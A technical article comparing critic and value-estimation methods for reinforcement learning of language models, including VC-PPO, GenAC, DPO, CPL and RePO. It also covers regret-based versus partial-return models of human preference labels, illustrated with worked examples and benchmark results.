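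A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 5.6% on AIME problems with ordinary PPO and 29.4% with value pretraining. Accuracy rose to 41.9% when Yuan and colleagues also used separate values of $\lambda$ for the critic's targets and the policy's advantages. GRPO reached 35.8%. More pretraining didn't always help: after 100 steps of policy training, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The drop at 150 steps was perhaps because the critic had begun to overfit.

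The critic's targets use $\lambda = 1$, so they are the final rewards. For the policy's advantages, $\lambda = 0.99$ gave 41.9%, compared with 29.4% for $\lambda = 1$. Yuan and colleagues argue that any value function can go into the advantage formula without biasing the policy update. This holds only at $\lambda = 1$, as the frozen critic in the two-token example showed. VC-PPO's best setting therefore relies on a critic that matches the current policy, and Yuan and colleagues stress that this match matters more when the starting policy is strong.

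### GenAC: a critic that reasons before it predicts

Shan and colleagues tested how well ordinary critics can learn even a single policy's value. They fixed an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model as the policy and trained critics of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to predict its success from partial solutions, with ten random seeds for each size. The test set had 14,190 prefixes from 1,024 problems, and the policy completed each prefix 16 times to estimate its true value. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and the results for each size varied sharply with the seed.

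Their explanation is that an ordinary critic must produce its number in one pass through a fixed number of layers, while working out a value may need many steps in sequence. But the theorem they cite shows that computing the *optimal* value can be as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time, whereas the critics in the experiment had to learn the value of a particular policy. Critic size also made a difference in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026), which found that a 0.6-billion-parameter critic could improve an 8-billion-parameter policy, but less than a critic of the policy's own size did.

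In GenAC (Generative Actor-Critic), the critic writes out its reasoning before predicting a value. Its prompt contains the problem, the partial solution, the size of the model that wrote it (such as 8B), and that model's recent average success rate (such as 0.29). The critic assesses the problem, the model's ability and the progress so far, then gives a score from 0 to 10, which is converted to a value between 0 and 1. It makes a prediction about every 120 tokens.

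The critic first imitates reasoning written by OpenAI's GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then rewards it with $1-(r-\hat v)^2$, where $\hat v$ is its prediction and $r$ is 1 if the policy's answer turned out right and 0 otherwise. For a prefix from which the policy $\pi$ succeeds with probability $V^\pi$, the expected reward is

$$1 - V^\pi(1-V^\pi) - (\hat v - V^\pi)^2,$$

which is highest at $\hat v = V^\pi$. Despite the reasoning, the target is therefore the same average outcome as in ordinary regression. During policy training the critic goes on learning from the current policy's answers, so the description in its prompt adds to these updates and doesn't replace them.

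At every size, this critic had a lower error than an ordinary one, and the error fell as the size grew. Given eight possible next segments of one solution, it picked the one with the highest reference value 33% of the time, against 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for guessing. Both critics scored low even though they had trained on this very policy, which is a warning for any method that uses a critic's predictions directly as advantages. Some of the misses come from noise in the reference values, each based on 32 completions.

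### How much the policy description contributes

Shan and colleagues measured the mean squared error of several critics with and without the policy description:

| Critic | With description | Without description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained as a critic | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| The same, after imitating GPT-5's reasoning | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 0.051 | 0.058 |

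GPT-5's typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.40 without the description and 0.36 with it, compared with 0.23 for the much smaller trained critic. Shan and colleagues attribute GPT-5's errors to not knowing how often a particular 8B model will finish a solution correctly. That is different from judging whether the solution is right so far, which GPT-5 can presumably do well. Poor calibration may also have contributed, since the trained critic had thousands of outcomes from which to learn the right scale.

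The comparison also shows that two figures give a critic little information about a policy. They helped every critic, but learning from the policy's actual results helped far more. The trained critic gained only 0.007 from the description, which is unsurprising because it had seen just one policy and could learn that policy's average success from the outcomes. A description should matter more when a critic has to judge several policies, or one that changes quickly, but the test included neither case. The test also removed the instruction to infer the model's ability along with the figures, because Shan and colleagues count that instruction as part of the description.

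*Know What You Don't Know (2025)* examines process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. It likewise defines the chance of success relative to the particular language model that will finish the solution. By that definition, state-of-the-art process reward models often overestimate success, possibly because their training labels came from language models that were better at finishing the solutions. A reward model that overestimates success could still rank partial solutions well, because ranking doesn't depend on how high the scores are overall.

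### Training results

Shan and colleagues trained the 8B model for 200 steps with each method and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. GenAC reached 51.9% in its one run. VC-PPO averaged 50.9% over three runs, with a best of 51.2%, and GRPO averaged 50.0%. All of GenAC's lead over VC-PPO's average came from two small competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. On the other four benchmarks, the two methods were within about half a point of each other, and GenAC's average across those four was slightly lower.

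GenAC's lead also took more computation. Shan and colleagues estimate that GenAC used about 2.1 times as much as VC-PPO and 4.5 times as much as GRPO, including pretraining. They argue that GenAC was still improving when the other methods had levelled off, and that longer segments would reduce the computation needed. They list $\lambda = 1$ for advantages among their training settings. If they also used it for VC-PPO, they ran that method with the setting that worked worst for Yuan and colleagues.

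At $\lambda = 1$, GenAC's critic is only a baseline, so an outdated value affects GenAC much less than it affects DVPO. GenAC also doesn't use its critic on the bare prompt, where the average reward of the eight sampled answers already provides a value. V0 makes its predictions on the bare prompt, and Zhang and colleagues leave values for individual tokens to future work.

### Checkable answers and the optimal value

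The evidence for both models comes mainly from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Zhang and colleagues also tried V0 on a set of science questions, and Shan and colleagues measured their critic's error on the same set, but neither group tested its model on human preferences. A developer could build V0-style records from a preference dataset that has numerical scores and identifies the policy that wrote each answer. Those records would describe the policies that wrote the data, so the developer would still need new answers from the policy in training and a reward model to score them.

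V0, GenAC and VC-PPO all estimate the value of a particular policy, and none of their targets contains a maximum. But if rewards are right-or-wrong and the policy described to the critic is the reference policy, the log-exponential formula can convert this value into the KL-regularised optimal value. For example, at $\eta = 0.1$, a success rate of 29% corresponds to an optimal value of 0.88.

The conversion needs accurate estimates of small probabilities, and GenAC's scale is too coarse for that. A success rate of 1% rounds to a score of 0, which converts to an optimal value of 0, although the true optimal value is 0.54. The next score, 1 out of 10, converts to 0.77. With graded rewards, as in most preference data, even an exact average wouldn't be enough for the conversion, as the two-token example showed.

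## When the preference labels themselves depend on future behaviour

So far, the labels have been judgements of finished answers, but people can also judge unfinished behaviour. In research on robots and games, they often compare segments, which are short clips that may start and stop in the middle of a task. In a chat, they may rate one reply while the conversation is still going on. Raters can judge only what they see, or they can also consider what is likely to follow. If they consider what follows, the label already contains an estimate of value, and that estimate depends on whose future behaviour they have in mind.

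### Partial return and regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two models of such labels. The usual model assumes that raters compare partial returns, the sums of the rewards within each segment. For segments $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, it gives

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\xi_1} r - \sum_{\xi_2} r\Big).$$

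The alternative assumes that raters compare regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of optimal behaviour:

$$\mathrm{regret}(\xi) = \sum_{t} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t),$$

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \sigma\big(\mathrm{regret}(\xi_2) - \mathrm{regret}(\xi_1)\big).$$

If transitions are deterministic, the intermediate values cancel, so a segment's regret is $V^*$ at its start, minus the rewards earned in it, minus $V^*$ at its end.

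Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid where every move has a reward of −1 until the player reaches a goal. One clip shows two moves towards the goal and another shows two moves away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that people choose the first clip 98% of the time.

In the two-token example, suppose raters see only the first token of each answer. They could also judge it by how $\mu$ would probably finish, which neither model assumes:

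| What the rater compares | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards within the segment | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Negative regret | 0 | −0.5 | 62% |
| Expected reward if $\mu$ continues | 0.1 | 0.5 | 40% |

### How people judged the clips

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The subjects learned to steer a delivery van around a grid. They gained 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Ordinary moves lost them 1 or 2 points, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The instructions described the points as dollars. After practising, each subject compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Knox and colleagues removed the data of people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

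The subjects looked beyond the rewards in the clips. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, they tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position relative to its start. On held-out preferences, the cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the partial-return model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Ignoring ties, the regret model gave the subjects' choices a typical probability of about 57%, and the partial-return model about 54%. The regret model was better, but it left most of the variation unexplained.

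Knox and colleagues also learned rewards from the preferences and calculated the best policy for each learned reward. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the other model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to one.

The regret model assumes that raters can recognise optimal behaviour. These subjects knew the rewards and had practised the task, although Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best route hard to find. A rater who has read half of a difficult proof may have much less idea of how well it could end. We also can't tell from the losses whether the subjects imagined perfect or merely competent driving, since the van's position would often improve by either standard.

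### What the usual loss learns from regret labels

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, ask what happens when a developer assumes partial return but the raters judge by regret. Both models have the form

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\xi_1} g - \sum_{\xi_2} g\Big),$$

where $g$ is the reward $r$ in one model and the optimal advantage $A^*$ in the other. The training loss is the same in both cases. With enough regret labels, the fitted function therefore approaches $A^*$, even if the developer calls it a reward.

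This holds even if a poor policy produced the segments. In the two-token example, 90% of $\mu$'s answers that begin with A end badly, but a regret label for the first token depends only on the best ending. The training target needs no maximum over continuations because the rater has already imagined the best one. If the rater imagines it wrongly, the data can't correct the mistake, which would affect the learned function just as a real difference in quality would.

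Using the exact $A^*$ as a reward does little harm. In every state, the best action has an advantage of 0 and no action has a positive one, so picking the action with the highest immediate score is optimal. For a complete text answer, the advantages add up to $R(x,y) - V^*(x)$, which ranks answers to the same prompt exactly as the original reward does.

A fitted advantage may miss this zero level, because adding a constant to $g$ doesn't change the predictions for segments of equal length. Knox and colleagues studied the effect in small grid worlds with artificial regret labels. Treating the fitted function as a reward made the policy avoid ending the task if it could collect a positive total by going round a loop, and move towards ending it if every loop had a negative total. Using the function as a reward performed differently from directly choosing the action with the highest fitted advantage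 in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and 73 of those differences were in the predicted direction. Text has no loops, because a prefix never recurs, but an error of 0.01 per token would still add 5 to the total reward of a 500-token answer.

### Contrastive Preference Learning

Fitting a reward to regret labels is difficult because regret depends on the optimal value for that reward, which changes whenever training changes the reward. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid this by training the policy directly. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy satisfies

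$$A^*_\eta(s,a) = \eta \ln \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)},$$

which follows from the formula for $p^*$ in the earlier proof. Hejna and colleagues use a version with a bonus for randomness instead of a reference policy, so $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ drops out. Their method, CPL, puts this expression into the regret model and minimises, leaving out the discount,

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\eta \sum_{\xi^+} \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \eta \sum_{\xi^-} \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big),$$

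where $\xi^+$ is the preferred segment. The policy's probabilities must sum to 1 in every state, which fixes the constant that caused trouble above.

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited preferences if the labels follow the regret model. If they don't, CPL can move the policy away from the optimal one. Suppose raters compare A with B at the first token, $\eta = 0.1$, and $\mu$ is the reference policy. Labels that follow the KL-regularised regret put A ahead by 0.27, and CPL raises the probability of A to the optimal 94%. If the raters instead expect $\mu$ to finish the answers, A is behind by 0.4 and CPL lowers its probability to 1.8%, the same result as steering by $Q^\mu$.

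Even when preference labels reflect the optimal policy's advantage, the data still need good coverage. With limited data, many policies can achieve the same CPL loss, and some of them give a high probability to actions that never appear in the data. Hejna and colleagues therefore give the rejected segment less weight, which favours policies that make the recorded actions likely. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that its algorithm can compete with a given policy if the data cover what that policy does, and extends its results to labels that compare single actions by the optimal policy's advantage.

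In six simulated robot-arm tasks, Hejna and colleagues trained CPL on clips from policies that succeeded about half the time. They generated the labels from the regret model, using optimal values from a separate policy with a 100% success rate. With one comparison for every two clips, CPL beat earlier methods on five of the six tasks when it received the robot's state directly, and was about as good as implicit Q-learning on most tasks when it received images. It also beat imitation of the best recorded episodes, so the information about optimal values in the labels led to behaviour better than the data.

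Tests with real human labels on D4RL walking and hopping data, using 100 or 500 preferences, gave mixed results. CPL scored higher than implicit Q-learning with a learned reward on one dataset (109.1 against 88.6) but lower on another (48.3 against 71.6). Hejna and colleagues suggest that the second dataset's labels may not follow regret, because one person produced them using rules planned in advance.

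### A language model as an optimal Q-function

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) applies the same idea to pairs of complete answers. Rafailov and colleagues derive it token by token. Adding up the optimal advantages along an answer gives

$$R(x,y) = V^*_\eta(x) + \eta \sum_t \ln \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so $V^*_\eta(x)$ cancels when we put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. DPO trains $\pi$ to predict the preferences from the remaining log-ratios. Rafailov and colleagues therefore interpret the language model's logits, the scores from which it computes token probabilities, as an optimal Q-function for the penalised objective.

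Rafailov and colleagues point out that any language model's logits are an optimal Q-function for *some* reward, so this alone doesn't make its answers good. DPO's contribution is to fit that implied reward to people's preferences. Different token-level rewards can also lead to the same optimal policy, so we can't tell from the log-ratios how a person would have scored each token. When the only reward comes at the end, a token's log-ratio times $\eta$ is the change in the KL-regularised optimal value caused by writing that token.

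In the two-token example, DPO learns the optimal policy if $\mu$ is the reference policy and it is trained on accurate preferences between all complete answers. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{R/\eta}$ and, at $\eta = 0.1$, begins with A 94% of the time. Ordinary regression on the same kind of fixed data gave B the higher value. DPO favours A because it learns a probability for each complete answer, and the probability of beginning with A is the sum of the probabilities of all answers that begin with A.

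This also means that who wrote the data affects DPO differently. If the comparisons cover every answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ determines how much each ending contributes, whoever wrote the data. In the earlier case where the reference model writes the good ending after A only 1% of the time, DPO therefore implies the correct value of 0.54 for A without reweighting the data.

The result requires labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model on total rewards, a network that can represent the optimal policy, and adequate coverage. If the data compare only the two endings after A, the probability of A cancels from the loss. DPO can then learn that the good ending is better without learning whether to begin with A or B. In real data, most long prefixes occur once, so many such choices depend on how the network generalises from other prompts. Rafailov and colleagues found that beam search, which keeps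 several likely candidates while writing, improved on ordinary sampling from a DPO-trained model. That suggests the learned probabilities contain some useful information about good answers, but it doesn't show that they are accurate optimal values.

### Regret that includes the behaviour policy

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, define regret differently. In their method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), it is

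$$V^*_\eta(s) - Q^\mu(s,a).$$

The first term is the best achievable value, and the second is the value if the behaviour policy continues. Here $Q^\mu$ also subtracts $\mu$'s later KL penalties. When a rater compares two next tokens after the same prefix, the first term cancels and the comparison depends only on $Q^\mu$. In the two-token example, B has lower regret under this definition, whereas A has lower regret under Knox and colleagues' definition.

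They include $\mu$ because preference datasets contain answers from many models. They cite *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, a 2025 analysis by Cho, Ju and colleagues, which argues that ignoring the behaviour policy can make it impossible to distinguish different decision problems using preference data, and can lead to a suboptimal policy. In the CPL example, a low rating for A could mean that A is a bad choice or that its writer usually finishes badly, and the method can't separate these explanations unless it accounts for the writer.

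To estimate regret without a separate value model, Kim and colleagues prove that

$$Q^*_\eta(s,a) - Q^\mu(s,a) = \eta\, \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{\text{later } s'} \mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid s') \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid s')\big)\Big].$$

For A at $\eta = 0.1$, with $\mu$ as the reference, the divergence between the optimal policy's ending and $\mu$'s is 6.7. Multiplying by $\eta$ gives 0.67, the gap between 0.77 and 0.1. RePO therefore extends DPO's log-ratio with a term that compares the trained policy with $\mu$ on later tokens.

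Kim and colleagues define the regret of a whole trajectory as the sum of the regrets at its steps. At $\eta = 0.1$, that sum is 0.38 for A with the good ending and 0.21 for B, so the rater should slightly prefer B even though A earned twice the reward. This is an odd description of how people judge complete answers, because it counts $\mu$'s usual failure after A against an answer that succeeded. The practical algorithm partly avoids this problem because it estimates the later term from the recorded ending alone and averages over the remaining tokens instead of summing. If $\mu$'s probabilities are unavailable, another version treats the recorded tokens as certain under $\mu$.

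Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on about 16,000 pairs for chat and 69,000 for mathematics. They compared RePO with DPO and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from good or bad labels on individual answers. The chat results below are the percentage of answers that a language-model judge preferred to a fixed model's answers, and the mathematics results are accuracies.

| Test and model size | DPO | KTO | RePO |
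|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled, 1.7B | 23.9 | 34.7 | 36.6 |
| Arena-Hard, 1.7B | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Arena-Hard, 4B | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| MATH, 1.7B | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| MATH, 4B | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

RePO beat DPO on every chat test, often by a wide margin. It didn't consistently beat KTO, which uses no model of the behaviour policy. The size of its lead over DPO in mathematics is uncertain, because the paper lists DPO's MATH score with the 4B model as 56.7% in one table and 63.7% in another.

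Kim and colleagues also cut the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and added training pairs that marked the shortened versions as worse. DPO's accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 72.6% to 77.7% with the smaller model, while RePO's stayed at about 80%. They conclude that RePO already builds in the preference for finished solutions, which DPO has to learn from extra data. None of these experiments used human raters. The chat labels were synthetic and the mathematics labels recorded correctness, so the results show that the objective can work well but not that it describes human judgement.

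### Complete answers, half-answers and different prompts

For two complete answers to the same prompt, the partial return model and the regret model of Knox and colleagues predict the same preference. Nothing remains to be written, so the regret of each answer is $V^*(x) - R(x,y)$, and $V^*(x)$ cancels when the two are compared. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the usual method of fine-tuning language models on preferences follows from either model. A developer therefore can't tell from a standard preference dataset which model its raters used. The choice between $V^\mu$ and $V^*$ comes up only when the developer assigns values to prefixes.

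Partial return and regret agree when the answers share a prompt, but they can disagree across prompts. Suppose one answer has a reward of 0.8 when 1 was possible, and an answer to a harder prompt has a reward of 0.6, the highest possible for that prompt. The first answer has the higher partial return, but the second has the lower regret. Numerical ratings of single answers are ambiguous in the same way, because some raters may grade an answer against an absolute standard and others against what the prompt allows. A score relative to what the prompt allows is closer to an advantage than to a reward. With such scores, DVPO's premise that rewards don't depend on the policy would still hold for finished answers, but scores for different prompts would not be on the same scale.

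Labelling a half-finished answer always requires an assumption about how it will end. Kim and colleagues point out that automatic labels for steps of a mathematical solution often come from having a model finish the solution several times, which gives the value of a step when that model writes the rest. A developer could tell human raters whose continuation to imagine. Knox and colleagues suspect that raters' training and the rating interface can influence whether they judge decisions or outcomes.

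### Rating one turn of a conversation

In a conversation, the state is everything said so far, the action is the model's whole reply, and the next state also depends on what the user writes back. A rater who sees one reply may consider how the conversation might continue. For example, suppose a user asks for help with a letter to a landlord but gives few details. The model could write a generic letter, worth 0.5, or ask what the dispute is about. The question is worth 0 by itself, but a model that uses the user's answer well could then write a letter worth 1.

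The question loses to the generic letter if judged by its immediate reward, but wins if judged by the best continuation. If the current model uses such replies well only 10% of the time and otherwise writes something useless, the question's value under that model is 0.1 and it loses again. This is the two-token example with replies in place of tokens, except that the user's behaviour adds chance. Luck doesn't affect ratings under the regret model, so a good question should receive a high rating even if the user gives an unhelpful reply.

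In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues apply this to models such as ChatGPT, whose developers fitted a reward to comparisons of single replies and then maximised it for each reply separately, as if the conversation ended there. The training code is the same whether the labels reflect immediate reward or regret. If the labels reflect only immediate reward, training ignores the rest of the conversation and would teach the model to write the generic letter. If the labels follow regret, the fitted score is the reply's optimal advantage, and maximising it one turn at a time is optimal for the whole conversation. Knox and colleagues consider the regret reading more consistent, but their evidence about people comes from the delivery task, where the subjects could see the whole map.

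A developer who instead adds up the fitted scores over a conversation must also choose their zero point. Comparisons don't determine it, but it affects the totals, since adding 1 to every reply's score would make long conversations look better than short ones. The regret reading sets the zero point by giving the best available reply a score of 0.

*CollabLLM* (2025) samples possible continuations of a conversation after a reply, using a simulated user, rather than relying on a rater to predict them. It scores the reply with a reward for the whole conversation, given the user's goal. Training then teaches the model to distinguish replies by the conversations they may lead to. In expectation, this "multiturn-aware" reward is a $Q$ value for the model that writes the later replies, interacting with the simulated user, rather than an optimal value.

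If the simulated model uses the user's details well only 10% of the time, the landlord question scores 0.1 and training discourages it. A saved score, like a frozen critic's estimate, would stay at 0.1 even after the model learned to use the details well.
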